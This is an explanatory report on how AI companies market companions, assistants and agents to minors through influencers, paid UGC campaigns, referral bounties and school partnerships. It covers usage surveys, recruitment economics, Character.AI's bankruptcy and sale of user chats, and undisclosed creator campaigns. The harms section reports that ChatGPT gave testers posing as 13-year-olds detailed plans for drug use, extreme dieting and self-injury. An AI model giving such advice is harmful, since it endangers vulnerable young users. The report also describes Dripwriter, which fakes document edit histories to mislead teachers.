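# Marketing AI Companions, Assistants and Agents to Minors Through Influencers and Schools

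## What is being marketed, and to which minors?

Companies market AI products to people under 18 through social media advertisements, payments to influencers, rewards for students who recruit other students, and agreements with schools. The products range from chatbots that help with homework to apps that act as a friend or romantic partner. By autumn 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, about two-thirds of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot.

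A minor is anyone under 18, but age 13 also matters because US law requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. AI companies tend to set their minimum age at either 13 or 18, and the choice depends a good deal on the kind of product.

### Companions, assistants and agents

A companion chatbot is an AI system that companies sell or people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented or famous characters, is a well-known example among teenagers. Its maker set the minimum age at 13 (16 in the European Union). In November 2025, with lawsuits over harm to young users pending, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversation with the characters, the feature that made the app popular, though those who meet the minimum age can still hold accounts.

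An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. *Talking to machines* (2026), a study by Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes assistants from companions by purpose: companies present companions as sources of connection and support, and assistants as tools for tasks, information and learning. The regulator adds that the boundary is blurring, since both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation.

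ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and users aged 13 to 17 need a parent's permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Age Restriction (Minimum Age Requirement)*, a summary of OpenAI's terms. Since August 2026 these users have had their own version. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, break reminders and tighter limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex. The company's rules for this version also prohibit the chatbot from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. These traits largely define an AI companion, so OpenAI has in effect tried to stop its assistant from becoming one for teenagers.

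OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages in addition to asking for their birth dates. According to its *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate draws on signals such as the topics a person raises, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. If the estimate is under 18, the account moves to the teen version, and an adult moved there by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI acknowledges that the prediction is imperfect. When the system concludes that a user has turned 18, it gives about a week's notice, then turns off the teen protections by default and unlinks any parent's account, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

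An AI agent acts for the user by browsing, buying, sending messages or completing coursework. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of email, where a chatbot helps with the wording and an agent could in theory read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. Meta opened Muse in September 2026 only to people aged 18 and over in the United States. OpenAI's Dots can watch for price drops or a scheduling clash and act on them. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) reports that Plus and Pro subscribers must also be 18 or older to have one, and that the free plan does not include them.

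So neither of these two agents is open to minors, with one possible exception. Thesis9 also reports that Dots have been on by default since 18 November in eligible workspaces of ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, unless an administrator opted out. Some first-year university students are 17, and whether they get a Dot in such a workspace presumably depends on the institution's settings and on what OpenAI knows about their age.

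App stores add their own age rating, which parents often mistake for the company's minimum age. Apple and Google derive the rating mostly from the developer's answers to a questionnaire about content. Parents can set a phone to block apps above a certain rating, but the rating involves no check on who signs up. The rating can also lag behind the product. According to the complaint Megan Garcia filed against Character.AI's maker in October 2024, the app was rated 12+ until that summer, when the rating rose to 17+.

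### Who pays whom

Companies promote these products to young people in six main ways.

| Form | Who pays | Who receives | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid advertisement | AI company | A platform such as TikTok or Instagram | A slot that the platform labels as advertising |
| Paid creator post | AI company, often through an agency | A creator, or influencer: a person who posts to an online following | A recommendation in the creator's own voice |
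| UGC campaign (for "user-generated content") | AI company or agency | Many people with small accounts, often per video or per view | Clips that look like ordinary users' posts |
| Referral bounty | AI company | An existing user, a creator or a student | New users, at a set price for each |
| Ambassador programme | AI company | A student, in money, free subscriptions or merchandise | Promotion to fellow students, online and in person |
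| Education partnership | AI company, in products, training, money or teaching material; schools may pay for licences | A school, an education ministry or a charity that works with them | A place in lessons and in teachers' habits |

The forms differ most in who appears to be speaking. An advertisement visibly comes from a company. A creator is someone the viewer has chosen to follow, a UGC clip seems to come from another student, and an ambassador may be a real friend. In a partnership, the recommendation reaches the pupil through a teacher. US advertising rules require promoters to disclose any payment or gift behind an endorsement, which they call a "material connection", but experiments on younger viewers cast doubt on how much disclosure labels help them.

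A flat fee for one video gives the creator no particular reason to care who signs up afterwards. A bounty for each sign-up does give the creator a reason to care, and it pays as much for a 14-year-old as for a 24-year-old unless the company excludes minors from the count. These arrangements can also be combined, so an ambassador might earn a bounty on top of free access, or a creator might run a UGC campaign on the side.

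Education partnerships are the hardest to classify as marketing. In the post launching its teen product, OpenAI also announced a partnership with the education organisation CodeAI to give students and teachers tools and resources for learning about AI. OpenAI describes the aim as teaching teenagers to understand the technology and to question it, and does not state a funding amount. The partnership may well achieve that aim, but it also puts one supplier's name in front of students who have not yet settled on a product.

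### How many minors use them

The fullest US figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025) reports that 64% had used a chatbot and 28% did so daily. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* puts ChatGPT well ahead at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23%, Meta AI at 20%, Microsoft's Copilot at 14%, Character.AI at 9% and Claude at 3%.

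In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, 57% of teens had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun or entertainment. Far fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

The most quoted figure on companions looks startling beside these. Common Sense Media, a group that studies and campaigns on children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that more than 70% had used an AI companion and half used one regularly. A year later the finding was circulating in a stronger form. For example, the Associated Press report *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) described more than 70% of teenagers as "turning to AI chatbots for companionship".

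In Australia, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% had used an AI companion.

The share of teenagers with an artificial friend is probably neither 70% nor 8%. The three organisations asked about different things. Common Sense Media described companions as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk with at any time, and counted anyone who had used one even once. Its 70% therefore includes a teenager who tried one for ten minutes out of curiosity. Only about a third of the sample had used a companion for social interaction or relationships of any kind, so "turning to chatbots for companionship" overstates the finding. Pew's 12% measures an activity, whichever product the teenager used, and would include someone who asked ChatGPT for advice after a row with a parent. The Australian 8% covers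 one category of product and leaves out children who confide in an assistant, which is why eSafety also set out to learn how far children use assistants in these personal ways.

Age and country also explain some of the difference. The Australian sample includes children as young as 10, which probably lowers its figure. Pew's 9% for Character.AI was measured a few weeks before the company closed open-ended chat to minors, so the current figure may be lower, and those teenagers may have moved to a rival app.

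Two British surveys often appear in the same discussions, but neither measures how common companions are among minors. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five respondents had interacted with an AI companion, but it surveyed only adults aged 18 to 24. For *Do AI Companions Understand?* (2026), McStay and Bakir surveyed 1,009 teenagers aged 13 to 18 in November 2025, all of whom already used companions. Their results show what such users believe (most thought these systems can think or understand), but not how many there are.

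The narrow measures come closest to agreeing. Pew's 9% for one companion app, its 12% for emotional support and the Australian 8% are all near one in ten. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so one in ten is about two million teenagers, a large number for products that can seriously harm a few of them. Assistants reach about six times as many. Because they reach so many, a campaign for a homework helper will also lead some teenagers to a confidant, whatever the company intended.

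### Harms and benefits

Recruiting minors to these products raises concerns about four kinds of harm. Emotional dependence is the most discussed, and Ortutay reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this kind of overreliance a "really common thing" among young people. The second is sexual content, and McStay and Bakir list exposure to adult material among the risks for teenage companion users. The third is unsafe advice. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds, and Ortutay reports that ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. The test, done a year before the teen version existed, shows what ChatGPT would produce when pressed but gives little indication of how often real teenagers press it. The fourth is spending, since companion apps commonly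 charge for subscriptions and extras, and more attached users find it harder to cancel. However, most teenagers who use chatbots use them for ordinary things and seem to get something from them. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), a British study, found that 47% of chatbot users aged 15 to 17 had used them for schoolwork, including revision and help with writing, and that some children found comfort in them. In Pew Research Center's survey, more teenagers expected AI to be good for them personally than bad. The evidence that AI improves their learning is weaker. OpenAI cites "promising gains" from its own early evaluation of tools like its Study Mode but gives no figure.

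### When recruitment becomes exploitative

A company markets to minors when it chooses the channel, messenger or message in order to reach them. Marketing reaches minors incidentally when it is aimed at adults but some minors also see it. Outsiders can rarely observe a company's intent, so they have to draw the distinction from observable evidence, such as what share of a creator's followers are under 18, whether the video is set in a school, how old the ambassadors are, and whether the bounty excludes minors. All of this evidence can indicate that a campaign for an agent targets minors, even if the agent's terms require users to be at least 18.

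Neither kind is wrong in itself. A clearly labelled advertisement for a revision tool that a parent could look up does not exploit the 16-year-old who sees it. Recruiting minors is exploitative when two conditions both hold. First, the recruiter gets the sign-up by relying on something that a young person is badly placed to resist, such as a hidden payment, trust in a friend or teacher, loneliness, or panic the night before a deadline. Second, signing up exposes that person to a harm or cost that the company knows about or could easily have found out about.

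Both conditions are needed. Under the first alone, an undisclosed plug for a harmless flashcard app would count as exploitation, though it is an ordinary breach of advertising rules. The second alone would cover every advertisement for a risky product that a teenager happened to see. A stricter critic might say that any recruitment of minors is exploitation because they cannot weigh these products at all. That position is consistent, but it treats the labelled revision tool the same as an account that pays lonely 14-year-olds to bring their friends to a romance app. A regulator with limited staff needs to tell them apart.

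Incidental reach can also meet the test once a company learns who is arriving and keeps paying. If a romance app aims a bounty campaign at adults and a third of the new users turn out to be at school, the first month may be an accident. By the sixth month, the company is paying to recruit minors, even if nobody there ever wrote that down as a goal. Age prediction makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because a firm that estimates its users' ages for safety reasons can also count how many of a campaign's recruits it later classes as under 18. That count comes late, though, because the software relies partly on how a person uses the account over time, while a bounty normally falls due at sign-up.

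## Why do AI companies recruit users this young?

AI companies have commercial reasons to recruit teenagers, even though teenagers have little money of their own for a $20 subscription. Habits form early, and someone who starts at 15 could be a paying customer for decades. Classmates also copy one another, and a student who opens an account for schoolwork may keep using it in private life and at work. OpenAI has stated these reasons most openly, but it was discussing university students, so applying them to minors is an inference.

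### An account for life

In June 2025 Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, told the New York Times about the company's plans for universities, in an interview that The Star republished as *Welcome to campus. Here’s your ChatGPT*. Belsky wanted every student to get a personal AI account on arrival, as they now get an email address. Many graduates turn their university Gmail account into a private one, and Belsky expected them to keep the chatbot in the same way, take it to work and use it for life. The account would be a "gateway to learning – and career life thereafter".

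Belsky also said that ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's earlier conversations, would make it "more valuable as you grow and learn". This benefits the student, but it also makes it harder to switch to a rival's chatbot, which would start without those years of conversation.

OpenAI also convened a panel of college students to help get their peers to start using ChatGPT. In spring 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, posted competing offers of free premium access for college students during exams. Google then offered free access through finals in 2026. If students tend to settle on one chatbot, a company that waits until they have salaries may find that they have already chosen a competitor's.

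Nearly all of these students were adults, but a 15-year-old reaches university about three years later, and a ChatGPT account opened at 15 carries on into adulthood. Google and Microsoft have a longer history in schools. The Times reporter wrote that both had pushed their computers and software into schools for years and courted students as future customers. This is the reporter's description, not a statement by either company.

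### When a young user is worth buying

Suppose a company pays a $20 bounty for each sign-up, as Perplexity has paid bounties for its Comet browser, and sells a subscription at $20 a month. Suppose too that half the price remains after the cost of running the service (a 50% margin) and that 5% of sign-ups become subscribers. All these figures are illustrative. A subscriber then yields $10 a month and the average sign-up yields 50 cents, so the bounty takes 40 months to earn back:

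months to pay back = bounty ÷ (conversion rate × monthly price × margin) = 20 ÷ (0.05 × 20 × 0.5) = 40

That is most of an American high-school career. The table varies the conversion rate and the time that subscribers stay.

| Share of sign-ups who subscribe | Months to pay back | Result per sign-up if subscribers stay 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | −$17.60 | −$10.40 | +$4 |
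| 5% | 40 | −$14 | +$4 | +$40 |
| 10% | 20 | −$8 | +$28 | +$100 |
| 20% | 10 | +$4 | +$76 | +$220 |

The talk of accounts for life comes from how much a company gains when subscribers stay longer. If they leave after a year, the company needs one sign-up in six to subscribe to break even, but only one in sixty if they stay for ten years.

The table overstates the value of the youngest recruits because it counts only from the first payment. A 14-year-old may well use the free version for four years before that. Suppose free use costs the company 25 cents a month, money received a year from now is worth about 10% less than money today, and 5% of recruits subscribe at 18 and stay for ten years. The average recruit is then worth about $25 today, but the bounty and the free use cost nearly $30, so the company loses money. An 18-year-old who could subscribe at once would be worth about $37 for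 a $20 bounty. On these assumptions, a company should pay to recruit first-year students but not schoolchildren, unless it fears that a rival will recruit the schoolchildren first.

A company can turn that loss into a profit if recruits bring in their friends. If each recruit, including those who come through friends, brings in an average of half another recruit at no charge, one bounty buys two sign-ups. The payback period in the first example falls from 40 months to 20, and the company gains about $11 on the 14-year-old instead of losing about $4. Schools suit this kind of spread because students of the same age see each other daily and have the same homework. A company can also skip the bounty by giving the product away through a school, and then it pays only for the computing.

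### Character.AI had the young users and still went bankrupt

Of Character.AI's more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million belonged to minors, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). That figure counts only users who admitted to being under 18, so the true share was probably higher. In 2024 the app-data firm Appfigures estimated in *How Big is Character AI* that monthly downloads had risen from about 1.1 million in the first half of the year to more than 4 million in the summer. Appfigures took the jump as a sign that children made up much of the audience, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin.

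Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a sworn declaration on the company's finances by its chief executive, Colin Adams. Subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, which the company introduced in mid-2025, rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month. Total revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, and the company was still losing $8–9 million a month.

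Computing was Character.AI's largest problem. It cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and $56.1 million over the first eight months of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which took the figures from 404 Media's report on the declaration. The 2026 figure averages about $7 million a month, more than the company's revenue in its best month. The 50% margin in the worked example was therefore generous, since Character.AI's margin was negative even before staff costs. A company that loses money on each month of use can't recover a bounty by keeping the user longer.

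The 5% conversion rate was also generous. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. If that price still held in August 2026, the subscription revenue implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of the 12 million people who used the app each month. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company counted about 163 million current and past users, so roughly 7% were still active. Some people will have opened several accounts, but most users still seem unlikely to keep paying for long.

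The users who stayed had formed a habit. Adams put average use at about 120 minutes a day. When a company charges a flat monthly fee and pays for every reply, heavy use raises its costs but not the fee, which may be why Character.AI turned to advertising.

It is debatable how much Character.ai's young audience contributed to its failure. The company's investment banker told the court that an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and obtained one proposal, which the company could not act on. The feedback was that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Much of that overhang came from harm to minors. However, Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reads the filings as an admission that the business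 was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

The computing bill supports Koebler. But other AI companies also lose money and survive on investors' funding, which the lawsuits seem to have cut off for Character.AI. Its revenue kept growing after it barred minors from open-ended chat in late 2025. Much of the growth came from advertising, so this does not prove that minors were worthless as customers, but it does suggest that the revenue they brought in was not worth the legal risk.

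Companies may still recruit minors for profit. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, presumably because they expected its users to pay eventually. A company with other income, such as Google, can wait much longer for that.

### The sale of the company and its chats

Disney's opening bid of $20 million in the Character.AI auction covers only certain assets, including a licence to intellectual property, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made a separate opening bid of $10 million in cash for the app itself. The LLC, backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it.

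On 2 December, Character.AI announced the auction result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Disney got its licence and certain legal claims for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. Together the bids total about 5% of the 2023 valuation.

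The sale of Character.AI would include its users' conversations, and 42 attorneys general had objected by late November. According to Constantin, the records for sale included chats in which characters drew children into explicit sexual exchanges, and chats in which users told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. They also included users' IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. In its privacy policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot message assuring a user that nothing would be shared without permission. In November the office appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to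 advise the court.

Character.AI now says that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, and that adults' data will be transferred only so that they can keep their accounts and chat histories. That removes the worst outcome, but the company can exclude only users it knows to be minors. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, the states have warned that the company may have filed children's data as adult data.

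Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. There is a precedent for destroying the models as well. In 2022 a US order required the diet company WW International and its children's app Kurbo to destroy models built on personal information collected from children under 13.

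Companies can train on users' conversations even if the users never pay, which is another commercial reason to recruit young users. How much minors' chats are worth is unclear. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, compared with $10 million in the opening bid. The winning bid's terms exclude the accounts of known minors, so the buyer was willing to pay that much without them.

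### Telling teaching from selling

Companies and universities give educational reasons for the same campaigns. OpenAI says the CodeAI partnership aims to promote AI literacy. Belsky's plan would give every student an account, including those who could not afford a subscription. California State University made ChatGPT available to more than 460,000 students to prepare them for an economy that uses AI, and its chief information officer argued that universities that take part can help shape the technology. These are serious reasons, and a pupil who has never used a chatbot may well be at a disadvantage to one whose parents pay for the best version.

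A company can have both motives, and often one person does too, so even sincere statements reveal little about which matters more. Evidence helps only where the motives would lead a company to act differently, such as when students graduate. A company that mainly wants students to learn would let them export their history to any rival, and would not convert school accounts into paid personal ones by default. Belsky's comparison with Gmail suggests the other motive.

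Who gets free access is also evidence of a company's motives. If the aim is equal access, most of it should go to schools whose pupils could not otherwise pay. Free premium months for every college student at exam time fit competition for customers better. Lesson materials are similar evidence. An AI literacy course that compares rival products and teaches when not to use any of them loses its sponsor some sales, so offering one suggests an aim beyond recruiting customers.

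The best evidence of a company's motives would be its internal targets, such as whether an education team's bonuses depend on sign-ups and later subscriptions or on what pupils learn. Outsiders rarely see these targets. Research is easier to observe, and Belsky said in 2025 that OpenAI had begun to fund studies of its chatbots' effects on education. If the company published a disappointing result and then cut back its student marketing, that would be hard to explain commercially. The unquantified gains it has reported so far fit either a commercial or an educational motive.

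## How do paid creators promote AI products to students?

Makers of AI study apps pay students to open new social media accounts and post about the app almost every day. The largest AI companies more often hire people who already have a following, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the best-documented cases, viewers could tell that a large company was involved, but the study apps' creators hid that they were paid. The study apps' posts also seem more likely to reach school pupils, although outsiders have almost no data on viewers' ages.

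### How a UGC campaign works

A user-generated content (UGC) campaign begins with an advertisement for creators. Studley AI, a tool that turns documents and recordings into notes, flashcards and quizzes, recruits students through an online form. The form requires no experience, only some sign that applicants are "coachable, charismatic and good on camera", and describes the work as an internship they can put on their CV. According to the newsletter Particularity, companies can also find creators through marketplaces such as Bounty and Methods, which supply ready-made scripts too.

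The recruit then opens a new account just to promote the product. Studley AI asks for one on TikTok and one on Instagram, with 5 to 14 videos a week. Even an account with no followers can reach a million viewers on TikTok, because its main feed, For You, mostly shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. A separate account also suits recruits who don't want their friends to see the videos. Numerade, which offers video lessons and study tools, tells applicants they don't have to use their personal accounts.

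The company supplies the script. Studley AI offers templates and coaching from founders who, it says, have generated more than 500 million views. An important part of any template is the "hook", the opening line or image that has to stop a viewer from swiping to the next video. Jenni, an AI writing app, built a whole series on the line "POV: You have an essay due". ("POV", for point of view, is a TikTok convention that puts the viewer in the scene.)

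Companies usually pay creators a small sum for each post plus a bonus that rises with views. StudiSpace makes a tool much like Studley AI's. YouLearn's *UGC Creator* advertises for people to promote an AI tutor, and Lumist.ai's *UGC Creator Application* recruits for an app that prepares pupils for the SAT, a US university entrance test. The terms are undated.

| Company | Videos a week | Basic pay | Extra pay |
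|---|---|---|---|
| Studley AI | 5–14 | $20 a post | Up to $2,000 a post, by views |
| StudiSpace | 10–20 | Up to $10 a post | Up to $2,000, by views |
| YouLearn | 4–7 | At least $25 a post | Up to $5,000 a post in all |
| Numerade | One a day | At least $25 a post | Bonuses; top creators make up to $1,000 a video |
| Lumist.ai | At least 4 | $200 a month | $3 per 1,000 views on videos that reach 10,000, plus 40% of the profit from referrals |

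YouLearn estimates that the work takes two to three hours a week, so its lowest rate comes to about $50 an hour. The estimate may be optimistic, but few jobs open to a 16-year-old pay close to that much.

In the last step, creators remake the clips that spread, again and again, with small changes. Most clips fail, and the company loses perhaps $20 on each. According to Indie Hackers, a site for people who build small companies, Jenni's essay series drew over 300 million views and brought in more than half a million dollars, or about $1.70 per thousand views. At that rate, a Studley AI post would need about 1.2 million views to cover the full $2,000 bonus, and Lumist.ai would lose money by paying $3 per thousand. Pay at these levels probably makes sense only if subscribers stay for a while or bring in friends, which is also what makes a bounty on a young user worthwhile.

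As part of their pay, Jenni gave creators $15 for each subscriber they referred, then $5 a month for as long as the subscriber stayed. That $5 is a sixth of the price of the $30 monthly plan and more than 40% of the price of the annual plan, which is 60% cheaper per month. Creators therefore earn the most by recruiting people who will keep paying.

Companies also recruit creators with similar pitches. NoteMagic AI and Studygenie use almost the same text as Studley AI, including the $20 a post, the $2,000 ceiling and the ambition to build the "#1 AI study tool in the world". Neuroly offers the same "viral templates" and recruits in the same six countries. The firms may share an agency or may have borrowed the wording. Either way, a start-up needs little money or skill to run one of these campaigns. Jenni had three people in marketing when its revenue rose from $2,000 to $533,000 a month in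 under two years.

### Why the videos do not look like advertising

Bilanz's *Wie User mit versteckter Werbung auf TikTok kassieren* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes an 11-second TikTok video with more than a million views. A young woman dictates her reply to a long break-up message, and a small box on the screen shows that she is using an app called Aqua Voice. In the other videos on her profile, partners break up with her by text for different reasons, and she uses Aqua Voice each time. The woman, Ceci Beck, was happily engaged when she made the videos and received more than $800 for running the account. Aqua Voice isn't a student product, but the study apps use the same method.

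In these videos, the app is a small part of a story about something else, and nobody mentions a price. Viewers also see the videos one at a time, so they miss the repetition that would reveal the campaign. That repetition is visible only on the profile page, which someone scrolling through the feed has no reason to open.

Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, found the same pattern in a 2026 campaign for Tea, a dating-safety app for women. One account had more than 60 million views across close to 300 videos, most of them about the same woman discovering that her partner was cheating. For about eight months she kept saying she would leave him "tomorrow". Indicator identified her as a professional creator in Miami.

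Indicator studied more than half a dozen such campaigns, for AI and other products, which together drew over 2 billion views in about a year. One marketer said in a webinar that the videos should feel authentic and that normal TikTok users "can't really tell the difference". The campaigns also plant comments that look spontaneous.

TikTok requires creators to disclose paid posts and provides a "Paid promotion" label, which none of the Tea accounts that Indicator reviewed used. Particularity cites research finding that undisclosed advertisements get more engagement than disclosed ones, at least in the short term, so a company that adds the label gets less engagement for its money. Indicator sent more than 60 accounts to TikTok and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US advertising rules. TikTok replied that it was reviewing them, and the FTC did not comment. Most or all of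 the videos then disappeared from several accounts, but it is unclear whether TikTok, the companies or the creators removed them.

Companies may soon need fewer students to promote AI products. Particularity lists several platforms, including Higgsfield and MakeUGC, that generate artificial creators, and Indicator reports that some marketers pay people overseas to film facial reactions for user-generated content (UGC) posts. These methods would spare some teenagers from becoming promoters, but they would also make the videos cheaper to produce, so teenagers would probably see more of them.

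### The investigation of Jenni

In November 2025, Indicator published Craig Silverman's investigation into the marketing of Jenni, an AI study app. Silverman identified dozens of accounts devoted to Jenni, part of a wave of thousands of undisclosed promotional videos for AI study apps. The campaign recruited young people by promising cash bonuses for viral videos, and at least one recruit appeared to be in high school. *Briefing* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2025), Indicator's weekly newsletter, describes the promoters as female student creators.

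One account, @studywithinez, opened in August and posted more than 100 variations on the same advice. In one video it used on-screen text to warn university students that an Oxford comma or a dash would now get them expelled for using ChatGPT. It urged them to use "a proper ai", such as Grammarly or Jenni, or risk being unemployed forever. Naming a second product beside Jenni makes the video look more like a friend's tip.

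None of the videos Silverman reviewed disclosed the payment in the picture or the sound. Some creators' profiles included a phrase such as "Building w/ Jenni", but more than a third did not mention the app. US rules call for disclosure in the post itself, so a line in the profile would not have been enough.

Mindgrasp, the Maryland company behind Jenni, also ran accounts that showed students arguing with professors and teaching assistants. Actors and company employees played the parts, and none of the videos Silverman reviewed had a notice saying they were staged promotions. Indicator reported that one account, @myangryprofessor, had over 8 million views and 6 million likes across more than 150 posts. Three likes for every four views is far more than TikTok videos normally get, so one of those numbers may be wrong.

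Robert Freund, an advertising lawyer who looked at the accounts for Indicator, thought the campaign probably broke the FTC's endorsement rules as well as TikTok's and Instagram's. This is one lawyer's opinion, but it is hard to see a defence for the videos Silverman reviewed.

Silverman has strong evidence of what the creators posted but weak evidence of who watched. TikTok publishes view counts but not viewers' ages. It asks users for a date of birth, so it could work out what share of Jenni's views came from accounts registered to minors, though some of those dates will be false. The views also don't show how many people went on to subscribe. The recruit who seemed to be in high school may have been 18, as many American pupils are in their final year, and other young recruits may have gone unnoticed. The count of accounts is probably too low, because creators who mention Jenni among other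 subjects are harder to find than those who post about nothing else.

The public evidence shows that Jenni's creators misled an audience that probably included minors, but it does not establish that the campaign exploited them. The campaign relied on a hidden payment and on fear of expulsion, both of which are hard for a 16-year-old to judge. The harm is less clear. A pupil who subscribed would pay up to $30 a month and might break a teacher's rules on AI, and the video gave no evidence that Jenni was any safer to use than ChatGPT. But the video's text was aimed at university students, and nobody outside the companies knows how many pupils signed up.

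### Campaigns aimed at school pupils

Some AI products are clearly aimed at high-school students. Lumist.ai is for the SAT, which most people take while still at school, and it asks for creators whose videos appeal to "high school and college-bound students". Undergraduation.com, which sells AI tools for university admissions, describes its users as high-school students. Its job advertisement, *Student Content Creator*, offers commission for every new subscriber a creator brings in. The company lets creators use their own style and voice, so the sales pitch can sound like one student talking to another.

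Lumist.ai is unusual in having a written age rule, which asks for creators aged 18 to 22 who are at college or have recently left high school. Studley AI and StudiSpace describe their ideal applicant only as "a student", although they may ask for a date of birth later. Companies have a reason to prefer adults, since contracts with minors are hard to enforce.

But a rule like Lumist.ai's protects only the person on camera. It does not limit the age of viewers, and an SAT app could hardly do that. A 19-year-old who took the test a year or two ago is probably more persuasive to a 16-year-old than a classmate would be, because the older student already has the university place that the younger one wants. Lumist.ai must approve videos before they are posted, so it could also require a disclosure in each one. Its terms for creators give detailed rules on views, posting frequency and referral codes,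 but they do not require disclosure.

Dripwriter comes closest to exploitation. Many schools use Google Docs, which keeps a history of each document that teachers can check to see whether a student pasted in a finished essay. Dripwriter enters the essay gradually, with pauses and edits, so that the history looks like real work. It is a simple AI agent, since it does the typing for the student. The company pays creators from $20 to more than $2,000 a post to promote it to "students" on new accounts, five to seven times a week. It can't plausibly be unaware that students risk punishment if a teacher finds out, because the product is meant to hide where the essay came from.

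Dripwriter's recruitment material doesn't specify school pupils, which leaves the same uncertainty about age. Teachers checking for AI use sometimes accuse honest students, who might reasonably want a way to defend themselves, but those students already have a true document history and gain nothing from a false one.

Numerade asks its creators for "in-class clips", and a regulator could check, without data from TikTok, whether those classes are in schools or universities. Little evidence has emerged of paid creators promoting Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, which are general-purpose agents, to school pupils. This is expected, since both products have a minimum age of 18.

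Brands approach minors to work as promoters. Fortune (2024) reported a survey by Whop, an online marketplace, in which one in three students under 18 had either received a sponsorship offer from a brand or knew someone who had. The survey wasn't about AI, and the share who had received an offer themselves could be much lower. If each student knows 20 others well, and brands approach students at random, an approach rate of 2% would produce the result. Whop also benefits from the idea that teenagers can make money online. Still, the survey suggests that offers to minors are common enough for most schools to have a few pupils who have received one.

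### Deals with established creators

Shibu (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* that the two companies have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months. The sponsored posts usually demonstrate an AI product on a real task. At its basic rate, Studley AI could buy 30,000 posts for $600,000. The large companies are paying for a person whom the audience already trusts, which anonymous clips can't provide.

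Microsoft has used a paid creator to promote its Copilot assistant in clearly identifiable advertisements. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, asks Copilot about dating, travel plans and imposter syndrome. Microsoft was in effect promoting a general-purpose assistant as someone to confide in. Most of the videos appeared on Copilot's own TikTok account, so viewers could see whose advertisement it was, but that account had only 176,000 followers, which limited their reach. The topics are those of a young adult (one question is whether credit-card debts survive death), but a 15-year-old might well ask Copilot the dating questions too.

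OpenAI has also been hiring creators. Modash's *Find influencers who have collaborated with OpenAI* lists 24 people who have published at least one sponsored post for the company. Modash, which sells data about influencers, estimates that 68% of the designer Ken Fulk's audience is in the United States and 11% is in New York, and that 27% of his followers are fake. A sponsor can check such figures before signing a creator, and can also ask how many of the real followers are under 18. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reported that the company was said to be making more of these deals.

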